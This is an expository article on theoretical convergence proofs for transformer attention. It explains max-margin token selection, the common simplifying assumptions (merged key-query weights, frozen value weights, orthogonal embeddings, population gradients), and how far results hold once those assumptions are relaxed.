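# Simplifying assumptions in attention convergence proofs and what changes when they are relaxed

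## What an attention convergence proof states and what it assumes

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, called its embedding. Attention is the part of the network that moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns non-negative weights that add up to one to the tokens in the sequence, then takes the weighted average of their vectors. An attention convergence proof establishes where the parameters, the attention weights or the prediction error end up when a specified network is trained on a specified kind of data with a specified training rule.

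In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image-classifying transformer from scratch for 400 passes over a standard set of small photographs. The attention weights began dense and disordered and ended up concentrated on a few salient patches of each image, while the parameters that control attention kept growing. A convergence proof is meant to derive this kind of outcome from the training rule, but every such proof so far has required a much simpler network than the one in the experiment.

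### One attention head

A transformer layer usually runs several attention heads side by side, each with its own parameters. Take one head. Let x₁, x₂, … be the embeddings of the tokens in the sequence, and let u be the embedding of the token for which the head computes an output, often the last one. A key matrix K turns each xⱼ into a key, Kᵀxⱼ. A query matrix Q turns u into a query, Qᵀu. The inner product of key and query is the attention logit of token j:

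zⱼ = (Kᵀxⱼ)·(Qᵀu) = xⱼᵀKQᵀu = xⱼᵀWu, where W = KQᵀ.

(Implementations also divide by a constant, which proofs usually absorb into W.) The softmax function then turns logits into attention weights:

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ).

Only differences between logits matter here, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. A value matrix V transforms the tokens, the head averages the results with weights aⱼ, and output weights turn the average into a prediction. When the prediction is a single number f, the value and output weights collapse into one vector v:

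f = v·(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …) = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + …

Each token xⱼ has a number v·xⱼ, and attention sets the weights for mixing these numbers. For a label y that is +1 or −1, Tarzanagh and colleagues define the token score as y(v·xⱼ), which measures how much the token would help the correct prediction if it received all the attention.

### A two-token example

Suppose the input is "good the" and the correct label is +1. Let "good" have the embedding (1, 0) and "the" the embedding (0, 1). The last token, "the", supplies the query. If K has the single column (2, 0) and Q has the single column (0, 1), the keys are 2 for "good" and 0 for "the", and the query is 1, so the logits are also 2 and 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the attention weights are about 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 for "good" and 1/8.39 = 0.12 for "the".

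With v = (1, 0), the token scores are 1 and 0, and the prediction is f = 0.88. Under the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yf)), the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.71, and the loss is 0.347. If all logits were zero, the weights would be one half each, the prediction would be 0.5, and the loss would be 0.474.

With v fixed, the prediction equals the attention weight on "good", so the loss stays above 0.313 and approaches it only as that weight tends to 1. Softmax never outputs exactly 1 for finite logits, so the gap between the two logits must grow without bound, and the entries of W must grow with it.

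The softmax makes this growth slow. If a is the weight on "good", a small change in the logit gap changes the prediction by a(1 − a) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 at equal weights, 0.10 at a gap of 2 and about 0.0025 at a gap of 6. The gradient almost vanishes when nearly all the weight is on one token, a state theorists call saturation.

### Training, in practice and on paper

Gradient descent lowers a loss L by repeated small steps against its gradient, the vector of slopes of L in each parameter. With parameters θ and step size η, the rule is

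θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

In the example, one step from W = 0 with η = 1 raises the logit of "good" by 0.094 and lowers the logit of "the" by the same amount, so the weight on "good" goes from 0.5 to 0.547. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This differential equation is often easier to solve than the sequence of separate steps, and it has no step size to control.

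The loss L can be either the empirical loss, which averages the error over a finite training set, or the population loss, which averages it over the whole data distribution, as if the training set were infinite. Much of the theory uses the exact gradient of the population loss, called the population gradient, whereas real training uses a noisy estimate from a small batch of examples.

### Three things a proof may establish

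The most familiar guarantee is that after a given number of steps, the loss L is within ε of its minimum. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this form. The model receives a sequence of T random vectors of dimension d and a list of q positions, and must output the average of the vectors at those positions. Gradient descent takes on the order of T²d/(ηε) steps, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the loss below ε.

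Directional convergence means that the weights divided by their norm approach a limit, even though the weights themselves grow without bound. In the two-token example, the entry of W for "good" rises exactly as fast as the entry for "the" falls, so the direction stays the same after the first step. With many inputs the limit is less obvious, and the main theorem of Tarzanagh and colleagues identifies it as a max-margin direction, which separates the chosen tokens from the rest as widely as possible for a given norm.

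A position-selection rule is a claim that attention puts nearly all its weight on one identifiable token or position in each input. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) study sequences in which most tokens depend on one earlier token, the parent. They show that, for sequences of length T, the trained first layer puts a weight of at least 1 − O(1/T) on the parent's position. Their theorem also bounds the loss, in a separate clause.

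The clauses are separate because a falling loss does not imply selection. To see this, we can add a second sentence to the example, "bad the" with label −1, and give the three words one-hot embeddings, vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If we freeze attention at one half each and train only v, the number attached to "good" rises to some c, the number for "bad" falls to −c, and "the" stays at zero. The predictions are c/2 and −c/2, so the loss tends to zero as c grows, even though attention has selected nothing.

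Training attention as well does not fully fix this. If W and v both start at zero and train by gradient flow, with attention learning at r times the rate of v, a short calculation gives gap + exp(gap) = 1 + 1.5rc², where the gap is the logit of "good" minus the logit of "the". At equal rates, the loss reaches 0.008 with 97% of the weight on "good". With r = 0.01, it reaches the same loss with only about 60% of the weight on "good". The weight tends to 1 if training runs forever, but the gap grows only like the logarithm of c², and c grows like the logarithm of training time. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) derives a similar pattern in a more general orthogonal setting. There, the scale of the value and output weights grows logarithmically, and the growth of the key-query scale depends on the ratio of the two learning rates through a squared logarithm.

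Published models show the same separation between learning and selecting. In the analysis of *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024), the feed-forward weights, which bypass attention, learn their association first, while attention is still close to uniform. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) sets the key matrix to zero for its simplest model, so attention stays uniform throughout training and only the value matrix learns. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that attention in its one-layer model shifts towards tokens specific to one next word and away from tokens common to many. Attention grows sparser, but the change slows to a logarithmic rate before attention settles on a single token.

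A low loss does force selection in one setting, which many of the proofs use. In this setting, v stays frozen and one token has a strictly higher score than the others, so the prediction is a weighted average of fixed numbers and reaches its best value only when all the weight is on the top-scoring token. In the first example, a loss within 0.001 of the minimum of 0.313 requires at least 99.6% of the weight on "good".

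Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, work in a version of this setting. Their model sees example pairs from a random linear function and has to predict the function's value at a query point, where every input is one of a fixed set of orthonormal feature vectors (perpendicular and of unit length). Call α the total attention on examples that share the query's feature. Averaged over the random functions, the squared error equals (1 − α)² plus the squares of the attention on each of the other features. The error cannot approach zero unless α approaches 1. Their theorem states the fall in loss and the concentration of attention as two results, but frozen value weights tie the two together. (The concentration is on a feature, which many tokens in the prompt may share, so "one token" needs a loose reading here.)

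Directional convergence implies that attention selects a single token if the limiting direction gives that token a strictly larger logit than the rest, because the gap then grows without limit as the weights grow. If two tokens tie for the largest logit under the limiting direction, that direction does not determine how attention divides between them.

### The recurring assumptions

The same simplifications return from paper to paper, and each one removes a particular difficulty from the mathematics.

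With a single layer, the attention head's inputs are the data themselves, which stay fixed during training. In a deeper network, the second layer's inputs change at every step because the first layer is still training, and the first layer's gradient has to pass through the second layer's softmax. Using a single head also simplifies the analysis, since multiple heads that start out alike have to become different from one another. Nichani and colleagues prove their theorem for two layers with one head each and leave this symmetry-breaking to future work.

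Most proofs train a merged key-query matrix W in place of K and Q. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites twenty papers that do so. The two forms can express the same functions because, as *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) sets out for a single head, the attention scores depend on K and Q only through their product. But merging removes a coupling between the two matrices. When they are separate, the gradient of K contains Q as a factor and the gradient of Q contains K, whereas the logits are linear in W. Zhang and colleagues show that the two forms train differently in attention without the softmax. Some analyses simplify further. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) describes a model in which key and query share one vector and the value matrix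 is the identity, an assumption taken from earlier work to keep the analysis tractable.

Freezing the value and output weights keeps the token scores constant. If these weights are trained, the token that should receive attention changes with v, and what v learns depends on where attention currently points. Huang and colleagues fix their one value parameter at 1, both because theorists often fix the last layer to study the earlier ones and because, in attention without the softmax, the best value of this parameter only rescales an output that the softmax already normalizes. They also show that this restriction has almost no effect on the loss achievable in their task, since the lowest reachable loss is exponentially small in a power of the number of features.

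Orthogonal or one-hot embeddings keep tokens from interfering with each other. If "good" and "bad" have perpendicular vectors, an update that raises the logit of one doesn't change the logit of the other. Each entry of the weight matrix then corresponds to one pair of tokens, so the learned matrix can be interpreted as well as calculated. Random embeddings are vectors drawn at random in fewer dimensions than there are tokens. They overlap, so every update also affects other tokens.

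With small or zero initialization, attention starts at or near uniform weights, where exp(z) is close to 1 + z and the softmax is almost linear. Such an initialization can also make different groups of weights learn at different times. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyses a stage of training in which, for a small scale parameter δ, the gradients of the value and feed-forward weights are of order δ² and those of the keys and queries are of order δ. To leading order, one can then treat the value and feed-forward weights as fixed and write equations for the keys and queries alone. Large initializations can lead to different training dynamics, such as the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move and the network behaves like a fixed kernel method (a linear model on features that never change).

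Population gradients remove sampling noise and preserve every symmetry of the data distribution. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, the data distribution treats all positions alike. With one-hot position vectors and a start at zero, the whole key-query matrix therefore stays proportional to one fixed matrix, with scale C(t), and the value matrix stays proportional to another, with scale α(t). This reduces a problem with thousands of parameters to two coupled equations. The attention on each correct position is then 1/(q + (T − q)exp(−C)). For T = 200 and q = 3, the sizes in their simulations, C = 5 puts 69% of the attention on the three correct positions together, and C = 10 puts 99.7% there. A finite sample would break the symmetry between positions at the first step.

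Staged training updates one group of weights at a time so that the proof doesn't have to track two changing groups at once. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (2023) first trains the value matrix with attention held uniform, then freezes the value matrix and looks for the best attention weights. The paper defends this split as an approximation because, early in ordinary training, the gradients of the value matrix are much larger than those of the keys and queries.

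Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so structure in the gradient carries over to the weights. Adam, the optimizer used to train most transformers, rescales each coordinate based on its past gradients, so that structure no longer carries over directly. Theorists often use sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, as a closer approximation to Adam.

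### Five proofs side by side

| | Tian and colleagues | Tarzanagh and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Nichani and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | One | One | One | Two, attention only | One |
| Key-query weights | Merged, together with the embeddings, into a table of token-pair logits | W fixed, one query vector trained (equivalent to training W) | Merged | Merged in each layer | Merged |
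| Value and output weights | Trained, much faster than attention | Fixed in the gradient descent theorems | Fixed | Fixed | Trained jointly at the same rate |
| Embeddings | One-hot in effect | Arbitrary, if the chosen tokens are separable | Orthonormal features | One-hot | One-hot positions, then random near-orthogonal ones |
| Initialization | Zero | Anywhere for a single training example; otherwise large and near the final direction | Zero | First layer zero, second a small multiple of the identity | Zero |
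| Data behind the gradient | One sample at a time, infinitely long sequences | Finite training set | Population | Population | Population |
| Staged training | No | No | No | Yes, two stages | No |
| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent in continuous time | Gradient descent | Gradient descent | Gradient descent | Gradient descent |
| Guarantee | Attention grows sparse but stops short of one token | Directional convergence | Loss and selection | Loss and selection | Loss; the proof also tracks attention to 1/q on each of q positions |

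No paper in the table makes every assumption, but none of the five covers Adam. A paper that relaxes one assumption tends to make another. Tarzanagh and colleagues allow arbitrary embeddings and a finite training set, but their gradient descent theorems require a frozen v. For v and attention together, they analyse the regularization path (the exact minimizers of the loss as a bound on the norm of the weights loosens) and leave gradient descent as an open problem. Wang and colleagues train both, but they assume perfectly symmetric data and exact population gradients, and they list a guarantee for finite samples as an open question.

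The more recent *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar tradeoff. It analyzes training with finite samples and random embeddings, and trains the value matrix as well as the merged key-query matrix. But its theorem covers only three gradient steps, of which the first and last update the value matrix and the second updates the key-query matrix.

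## Convergence to max-margin token selection when the value weights are fixed

In the two-token example, W grew without bound while its direction stayed the same. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved a version of this, with v frozen, for finite training sets in which some direction separates the chosen tokens from the rest. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) then extended the argument from one trained query vector to a full merged key-query matrix.

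### Scores, keys and the hard-margin problem

Suppose there are n training inputs of T tokens each, and a single trained vector p serves as the query for all of them, so a token with key k has attention logit k·p. In practice, p could be a tunable prompt or the classification token that vision transformers add to each image. Training p is equivalent to training W if every input shares the same query u and the tokens serve as their own keys. Then p = Wu, and under gradient descent on W, Wu follows the same path as p does under gradient descent on p, provided that the starting points match and the step size for W is the step size for p divided by ‖u‖².

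Since v is frozen, each token keeps its score y(v·x) throughout training. The optimal token of an input is the one with the highest score. It is optimal only relative to v. If v is a random vector, as in the simulations below, the optimal token may carry no information about the label. Tarzanagh and colleagues freeze v partly because a trainable head could bring the training loss to zero by itself, which would reveal little about attention.

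Now pick one token from each input and write k⋆ for its key. The hard-margin problem asks for the shortest vector p such that

(k⋆ − kₜ)·p ≥ 1 for every other token t, in every input.

This is the problem a support vector machine solves to separate two classes of points with the widest possible gap, except that here the separation is between tokens of the same input. The solution p̂ points in the max-margin direction for the chosen tokens. The margin is 1/‖p̂‖, the smallest logit gap that the unit vector in that direction produces.

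In the two-token example, the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and p̂ = (0.5, −0.5). The rest of this section uses a slightly larger example. Input A has keys (1, 0) and (0, 0), and input B has keys (0, 2) and (0, 0). In both, the token at the origin has score 0 and the other has score 1. The theorem allows keys and scores to vary independently, as they can here. To select the better tokens, p = (p₁, p₂) must satisfy p₁ ≥ 1 and 2p₂ ≥ 1, so p̂ = (1, 0.5). p₂ can be smaller than p₁ because B's tokens are further apart than A's.

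Separability means that some p satisfies all the inequalities. It can easily fail. If two inputs contain the same two tokens but have opposite labels, the token with the higher score in one input has the lower score in the other, and no single p can rank the two keys both ways. But if all labels are +1 and the matrix that turns tokens into keys is invertible, the optimal tokens are always separable (assuming no ties), because some p ranks the keys in the same order as v ranks the tokens.

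### Why the norm grows and the direction settles

The theorem's assumption about the loss is weak. As a function of yf, the loss must be strictly decreasing, with a derivative that is bounded and Lipschitz (so it has no jumps) on every bounded interval. The loss doesn't have to be convex. The logistic loss and the linear loss −yf both qualify.

In ordinary logistic regression, max-margin directions arise from the exponential tail of the loss, whereas here they arise from the exponential in the softmax. With v frozen, every prediction is an average of fixed numbers, so it stays in a bounded interval where the slope of the loss lies between two positive constants. The choice of loss can therefore change how strongly each input influences p, but not which max-margin direction corresponds to a given token selection. The loss does affect the path p takes during training. In an experiment with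 two optimal tokens of different scores, Tarzanagh and colleagues found that the linear loss favoured the high-scoring token early in training and the logistic loss favoured the low-scoring one.

The simplest version of the argument assumes that all non-optimal tokens in an input have the same score. Let a be the attention weight on the optimal token and g the difference between its score and that of the others.

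1. No finite p minimizes the loss. The softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so each signed prediction yf stays strictly below the highest score in its input. Multiplying a separating p by ever larger numbers brings every prediction as close to that ceiling as desired. (This uses the fixed v, which keeps the ceiling in place, and separability, which makes it approachable.)

2. The gradient is not zero at any finite p. For each input, the rate at which a small move along p̂ lowers the loss is |ℓ′|·g·a(1 − a)·D, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss and D is the average of (k⋆ − kₜ)·p̂ over the non-optimal tokens, weighted by their attention. Since p̂ satisfies the inequalities, D is at least 1, and all the other factors are positive. (This uses the fixed v, separability and the equal scores. It also uses the merged matrix, because the logits have to be linear in the trained parameters.)

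3. The norm of p grows without bound. With a small enough step size η, each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖². The loss can't fall below the value that the highest scores allow, so the gradient must tend to zero. By step 2 it isn't zero at any finite p, which leaves only one way for this to happen. (The fixed v supplies the lower bound and a single step size that works everywhere.)

4. The hardest comparisons dominate. Take a single training input and rescale the current p to the length of p̂. Unless it already points in the same direction, at least one of its logit gaps is below 1, because p̂ is the only vector of that length with every gap at least 1. As the real p grows, the softmax gives the tokens with the smallest gaps exponentially more attention than the other non-optimal tokens. The average D for the current direction therefore drops below 1, while D for p̂ is still at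 least 1. So once p is long enough, a move along p̂ lowers the loss faster than a move of the same length along p, unless the two directions are already nearly the same. (This uses separability and the linear logits of the merged matrix.)

5. The direction converges. For any small ε, once p is long enough, each step adds at least 1 − ε times as much to p's component along p̂ as it adds to p's norm, apart from corrections with a finite total. As the norm tends to infinity, the cosine of the angle between p and p̂ tends to 1. (This uses the merged matrix again: the vector that moves along its own negative gradient is the same vector whose direction the theorem describes. When K and Q train separately, their product doesn't move along its own negative gradient.)

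For inputs A and B, gradient flow from p = 0 with the loss −yf starts in the direction (1, 2), since B's tokens are further apart and B has the larger gradient. But B's logit gap then grows faster, so its attention saturates sooner and its gradient shrinks. The ratio p₁/p₂ rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.84 at time 10 and 1.63 at time 1,000, toward the max-margin value of 2. By time 1,000, attention puts more than 99.7% of its weight on the better token in both inputs, while the direction of p is still changing.

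### Several inputs and local solutions

With one training input and equal non-optimal scores, Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the direction of the optimal token from any starting point. With more inputs, the norm still goes to infinity under the same assumptions, but the limiting direction can depend on where training starts. They show this with two inputs of two tokens each in two dimensions, where two starting points lead to different max-margin directions.

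The reason is the factor a(1 − a). With one input, it multiplies both sides of the comparison in step 4 and cancels, even if attention has nearly saturated on the wrong token. With two inputs, each has its own factor, and one can be exponentially smaller than the other.

Changing only the key of B's better token, from (0, 2) to (−2, 1), gives an example of the failure. The better tokens are still separable, with p̂ = (1, 3), and a small-step run from p = 0 converges to that direction. A run from p = (5, 0) starts with 99.3% of A's attention on the better token and 99.995% of B's on the worse one. The factor a(1 − a) is about 146 times larger for A than for B. A's gradient keeps moving p along (1, 0), which widens B's mistaken gap twice as fast as A's correct one. The direction of p converges to (1, 0), and attention saturates on the better token in A but on the worse token in B.

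Unequal scores can cause the same problem within a single input. Suppose attention already favours a token with a middling score, the token with the next-largest logit has a low score, and the best token's logit is smaller still. The low-scoring token receives most of the remaining attention, and the best token receives too little to affect the gradient much. The gradient therefore mainly moves p away from the low-scoring token, and the middling token's lead grows.

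Tarzanagh and colleagues turn this into a definition. For a given choice of tokens, they solve the hard-margin problem and call a token a neighbour if its gap to the chosen token is exactly 1 under the solution. The choice is locally optimal if every chosen token has a higher score than all its neighbours. (In the modified example, B's worse token leads its only competitor by 2, so it has no neighbours and meets the condition trivially.) Their main theorem drops the equal-score assumption. It shows that each locally optimal choice has a narrow cone around its max-margin direction. If gradient descent starts inside this cone and far enough from the origin, it converges in direction to the max-margin solution.

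The proof's minimum starting norm depends on the margin, the number of tokens, the length of the keys and the score differences. These constants imply that attention already puts at least 97% of its weight on the chosen token of every input at the start. The cone is also narrow. For the original inputs A and B, the constants allow a start at most about 6 degrees from p̂, although the run from zero begins 37 degrees away and still converges. A sharper proof could well enlarge the region. As it stands, the local theorem describes how attention concentrates further on tokens it has already selected, but not which tokens ordinary training would select.

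The obstacle is the path gradient descent takes, since the lowest loss does favour the optimal tokens. For separable data where each input has a unique optimal token, Tarzanagh and colleagues show that the exact minimizer of the loss under a norm bound tends to the globally best direction as the bound loosens, regardless of how the other scores are arranged. They also show that, when scores are distinct and keys are in general position, norm-bounded minimizers restricted to a small cone around a direction can converge to that direction only if it belongs to a locally optimal choice of tokens. This is good evidence that the definition of local optimality captures the possible limits of gradient descent, but it isn't a proof about gradient descent.

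### From one query vector to a full matrix

With a single vector p, every input has the same query. Tarzanagh and colleagues extend this setting by giving input i its own query zᵢ, so the logit of a token x is xᵀWzᵢ. This is still linear in W, and the hard-margin problem keeps its form. The task is to find the W with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) such that (x⋆ − xₜ)ᵀWzᵢ ≥ 1 for every non-chosen token xₜ. If K and Q are separate, norm-bounded minimizers tend to have a small nuclear norm of KQᵀ rather than a small Frobenius norm.

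A full matrix makes separability much easier to satisfy. If the embedding dimension d is at least T − 1 and at least the number of training inputs n, adding any amount of Gaussian noise to the embeddings makes the dataset separable with probability one. This holds for every choice of tokens, including the worst ones, so only the scores can favour one selection over another. Language models are far from satisfying d ≥ n, because they train on vastly more sequences than they have embedding dimensions. The condition is only sufficient, however, and structured data may be separable without it.

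For more than one input, Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that W grows without bound from any start if each optimal token is unique and either all non-optimal tokens of an input have equal scores or every non-optimal token is a neighbour of the optimal one. They expect neighbours everywhere when d is large, by analogy with results on ordinary support vector machines. Convergence to the globally best direction takes more. Their theorem starts at W = 0, requires the first gradient step to separate the optimal tokens already, makes that step very large, and then assumes that all later iterates continue to separate them by a fixed margin. The last condition concerns the training run itself, so one can't check it from the data without further work. (An appendix gives a condition on the gradients that implies it.)

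They also conjecture that global convergence holds for almost all datasets under two conditions. Every non-optimal token must be a neighbour, and every wrong selection must have an optimal token among its neighbours in at least one input where the selected token is not optimal. The best selection would then be the only locally optimal one.

Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, later proved global convergence for several inputs, with a rate, under different conditions. In this result they keep v fixed and train W by normalized gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length. The non-optimal tokens in an input must have equal scores, and tokens from different inputs must be nearly orthogonal, except that optimal tokens of inputs with the same label must be strongly aligned. The initial W may point in any direction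 but must be small, since gradients vanish where the softmax is saturated. In the failure above, B's better key pointed against A's and training began with attention saturated on a wrong token. These conditions exclude both. For Gaussian tokens, near-orthogonality requires a dimension of order n²T², up to logarithmic factors, which is a much stronger requirement than separability.

### What the simulations found

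Tarzanagh and colleagues tested the one-vector model in 1,000 trials with four inputs of six tokens each, in dimensions from 2 to 500. They drew the tokens and v uniformly from the unit sphere, assigned labels at random and ran normalized gradient descent for 1,000 steps. They counted attention as saturated if the average weight on the selected tokens was at least 1 − 10⁻⁵.

In two dimensions, attention often failed to saturate because there is little room to separate six tokens in each of four inputs at once, especially with random labels. In those cases, p settled at a finite length and attention stayed spread over several tokens. In higher dimensions, attention saturated and the selected tokens were almost always locally optimal. The share of runs that reached the globally best selection also rose with the dimension. When attention saturated, the average correlation between the trained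 p and the predicted max-margin direction was 0.997.

The 0.997 figure supports the theory's prediction of direction once the selected tokens are known. It doesn't test whether one could have predicted the selection in advance, because the researchers computed each prediction by solving the hard-margin problem for the tokens that the trained attention had selected. The optimizer also differed from the plain gradient descent assumed in the theorem. In a separate comparison, plain gradient descent took longer to saturate because its gradients vanished, and the growth of p levelled off.

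In less than 1% of the problems, attention saturated on a token that had a neighbour with a higher score, which the definition of local optimality rules out. The score differences were mostly close to zero, and Tarzanagh and colleagues attribute the mismatch to stopping after finitely many steps. The trained p still had an average correlation above 0.99 with the max-margin direction for the selected tokens.

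For the full matrix W, Tarzanagh and colleagues ran 500 random problems at each dimension, each with five inputs of five tokens. The share that converged to the globally best direction approached 100% as the dimension grew. Problems converged to this direction more often than they met the paper's condition that every non-optimal token be a neighbour, so the condition seems stricter than necessary. When the margin for the optimal tokens was small, or when no W could separate them, gradient descent tended to converge to a different token selection with a larger margin.

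All of this assumes a linear prediction head, which makes the best output a single token. Tarzanagh and colleagues also tried a fixed nonlinear head that sets negative coordinates to zero and adds up the rest. Attention then often kept several tokens, and the single-token max-margin direction matched the trained W poorly. They proposed that W instead has a growing component that suppresses the unwanted tokens and a finite component that sets the proportions among the remaining ones. When they fitted both components to the token weights from training, the average correlation with W exceeded 0.99 in the higher dimensions they tested. They have no convergence proof for this case, and they left out runs in which any token's weight fell between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, where it is unclear whether attention kept or dropped the token.

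## Three views of what the simplified proofs show about real training

The max-margin theorems hold for a network with frozen value weights and either a merged key-query matrix or a single query vector. Nobody trains a language model that way, and researchers hold three views of what such proofs show about ordinary training. The *convenience view* is that the assumptions make the mathematics possible and the network would learn the same mechanism without them. The *dependence view* is that the assumptions partly determine what the network learns, so a proof can describe a training path or a solution that doesn't occur in the real network. The *early-order view* is that a good simplification captures which weights learn first, even if it is wrong about the end of training. Few researchers hold the same view about every assumption.

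### Assumptions as conveniences

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) state the convenience view most clearly in *Unveiling Induction Heads*. They study sequences in which each token depends on several earlier ones, using a network with two attention layers and a feed-forward block between them. In their proof, training updates the feed-forward block first, then the first attention layer, and finally a single number that sets how sharply the second attention layer focuses. They describe this schedule as "primarily used for analytical convenience" and report similar results when all the weights train at once.

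In the proof, the feed-forward block converges exponentially fast, the first attention layer at a polynomial rate, and the last number only logarithmically. Each block has nearly finished before the next has moved far, so the three stages should appear even without a schedule.

The argument has a gap because the proof derives each rate with the other blocks held at favourable values. The exponential rate, for instance, assumes that every first-layer head already concentrates on its own position at the start. When Chen and colleagues trained all the blocks together, the network first favoured a wrong set of earlier tokens, and the right set ended with about 60% of the feed-forward weight instead of nearly all of it. They count this as the same mechanism. That seems fair for the attention heads, which did each come to focus on one earlier token, but less fair for the feed-forward block, where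 the right set should take over completely under the theorem.

Researchers defend other assumptions in much the same way. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares merged and separate key-query weights in attention without the softmax, and justifies merging them because both learn a similar diagonal matrix when data is plentiful. *Context Collapse* (2026) defends removing the softmax itself, partly on the grounds that in the simplified model Adam still beats stochastic gradient descent, the gradient noise still has heavy tails, and the loss surface is still badly conditioned (much steeper in some directions than in others). These are real similarities in how the two models train, but they are weak evidence about token selection, because a model without the softmax has no attention weights that add up to one and therefore can't saturate.

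If the convenience view is right, dropping an assumption should change the speed of learning and the constants in the theorem, and perhaps make the predicted pattern less clean, but attention should still select the same tokens for the same purpose. A run on the same data that failed to learn, or that reached an equally low loss by attending to different tokens, would count against the view. Almost any result can be described as showing "similar patterns", so the view is testable only if one decides beforehand how much of the predicted pattern must remain.

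### Assumptions that change the answer

Zhang and colleagues argue that the course of training depends on how the key and query weights are parameterized. In attention without the softmax, a model with a merged key-query matrix learns its task in one abrupt step, whereas a model with separate matrices learns it piece by piece over several steps. Both reach the same solution if training runs to convergence. If training stops early, between two steps, the model with separate matrices performs a different computation from the one in the merged proof. They ask that future studies "take the parametrization factor into account".

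The final error can differ too. In the data-poor runs of *Spin glass model of in-context learning*, separate matrices ended with lower error on new data than merged ones, although their training curves looked alike. This is almost the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found, which suggests that the effect of merging depends on the amount of data.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, write that merging the matrices "remains unrealistic in practice". They also object that existing analyses pay little attention to Adam. In their own setting, a transformer trained by sign gradient descent fits noisy data quickly but does badly on new data. Its attention becomes sparse, but by memorizing noise. A proof could therefore be right that trained attention concentrates but wrong about what it concentrates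 on.

The choice of optimizer also affects how much the other assumptions matter. Rotating the coordinate axes does not change the path gradient descent takes from a zero start, so a proof can replace any set of perpendicular unit embeddings with one-hot vectors without losing generality. Sign descent treats each coordinate separately, and a rotation changes its path. For optimizers of this kind, Li and colleagues call it essential to assume that the data vectors have few non-zero entries.

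Something similar holds for the starting weights. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a common reason for starting with small weights, which is that they produce richer behaviour than the kernel (lazy) regime. That is a good reason to study small starting weights, but it also means that their scale helps produce the behaviour under study.

These objections have not changed practice much. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites the "markedly different learning trajectories" that Zhang and colleagues found but still uses a merged matrix. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) merges the matrices, drops the softmax and sets the value matrix to the identity, all to make the analysis easier.

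If the dependence view is right, dropping an assumption should change something that matters to the network's users, such as the tokens the network attends to, its solution at a given stopping time or its error on new data. Following the same path more slowly or with more noise would not be enough to support the view. The view would be much weaker for a given assumption if the simplified and full models passed through the same solutions across a wide range of dataset sizes and stopping times.

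### Output first, attention later

Many proofs let the value and output weights learn faster than attention, or train them first. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, suggest that this assumption "may reflect a necessary order of learning". Their network must learn to recognize strings that contain a target symbol, which is not specified in advance. They prove that a single attention step followed by full training of the output fails for some target symbols. Training succeeds if one output step comes first.

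Their explanation is that attention gets no signal about the target until the output weights are informative. One can check this for a single head. Its prediction f is the attention-weighted average of the numbers v·xⱼ, so the slope of f in the attention logit of token j is

∂f/∂zⱼ = aⱼ(v·xⱼ − f).

If v is zero, every slope in the attention logits is zero, so attention can't change. If v is random, the informative token may have a value v·xⱼ below the current average f. For an input with label +1, gradient descent then lowers the logit of the token that attention should select. The output weights don't have this problem, because the slope of f in v is the weighted average of the token vectors, which is usually non-zero even when attention is uniform. In the earlier example with "good the" and "bad the", training v alone under uniform attention brought the loss to zero.

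This gives the early-order view its best argument, because it rests on the structure of the attention head and applies well beyond one dataset. It also gives a reading of the theorems with frozen value weights: a frozen, informative v stands for the state of the network once the output has learned. (The reading is approximate, since in ordinary training the output keeps changing while attention saturates.)

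Other analyses find a similar order. In *Focus and Dilution* (2026), small initial weights keep the keys and queries close to zero throughout the first stage, while the other weights grow and align. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, the feed-forward weights learn first, then the value matrix, then attention. Even under sign descent, Li and colleagues find a very short first stage in which the value weights settle while the keys and queries stay near their starting point.

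Vural and colleagues study early training for a different reason. Overlapping embeddings make the full course of training very hard to follow, so their three-step proof examines only what they call the "early phase". They report a similar relationship between model size, data and sequence length when they train the network to a low loss, and they suspect that some of their technical conditions are artifacts of the three-step analysis. Their "early phase" differs from the start of ordinary training because, like Han and Ghoshdastidar, they make the attention step so large that one update brings attention close to saturation. Ordinary training takes many small steps to get there. The proofs capture the direction of the first gradients but leave out the feedback that would follow if attention and output kept adjusting to each other.

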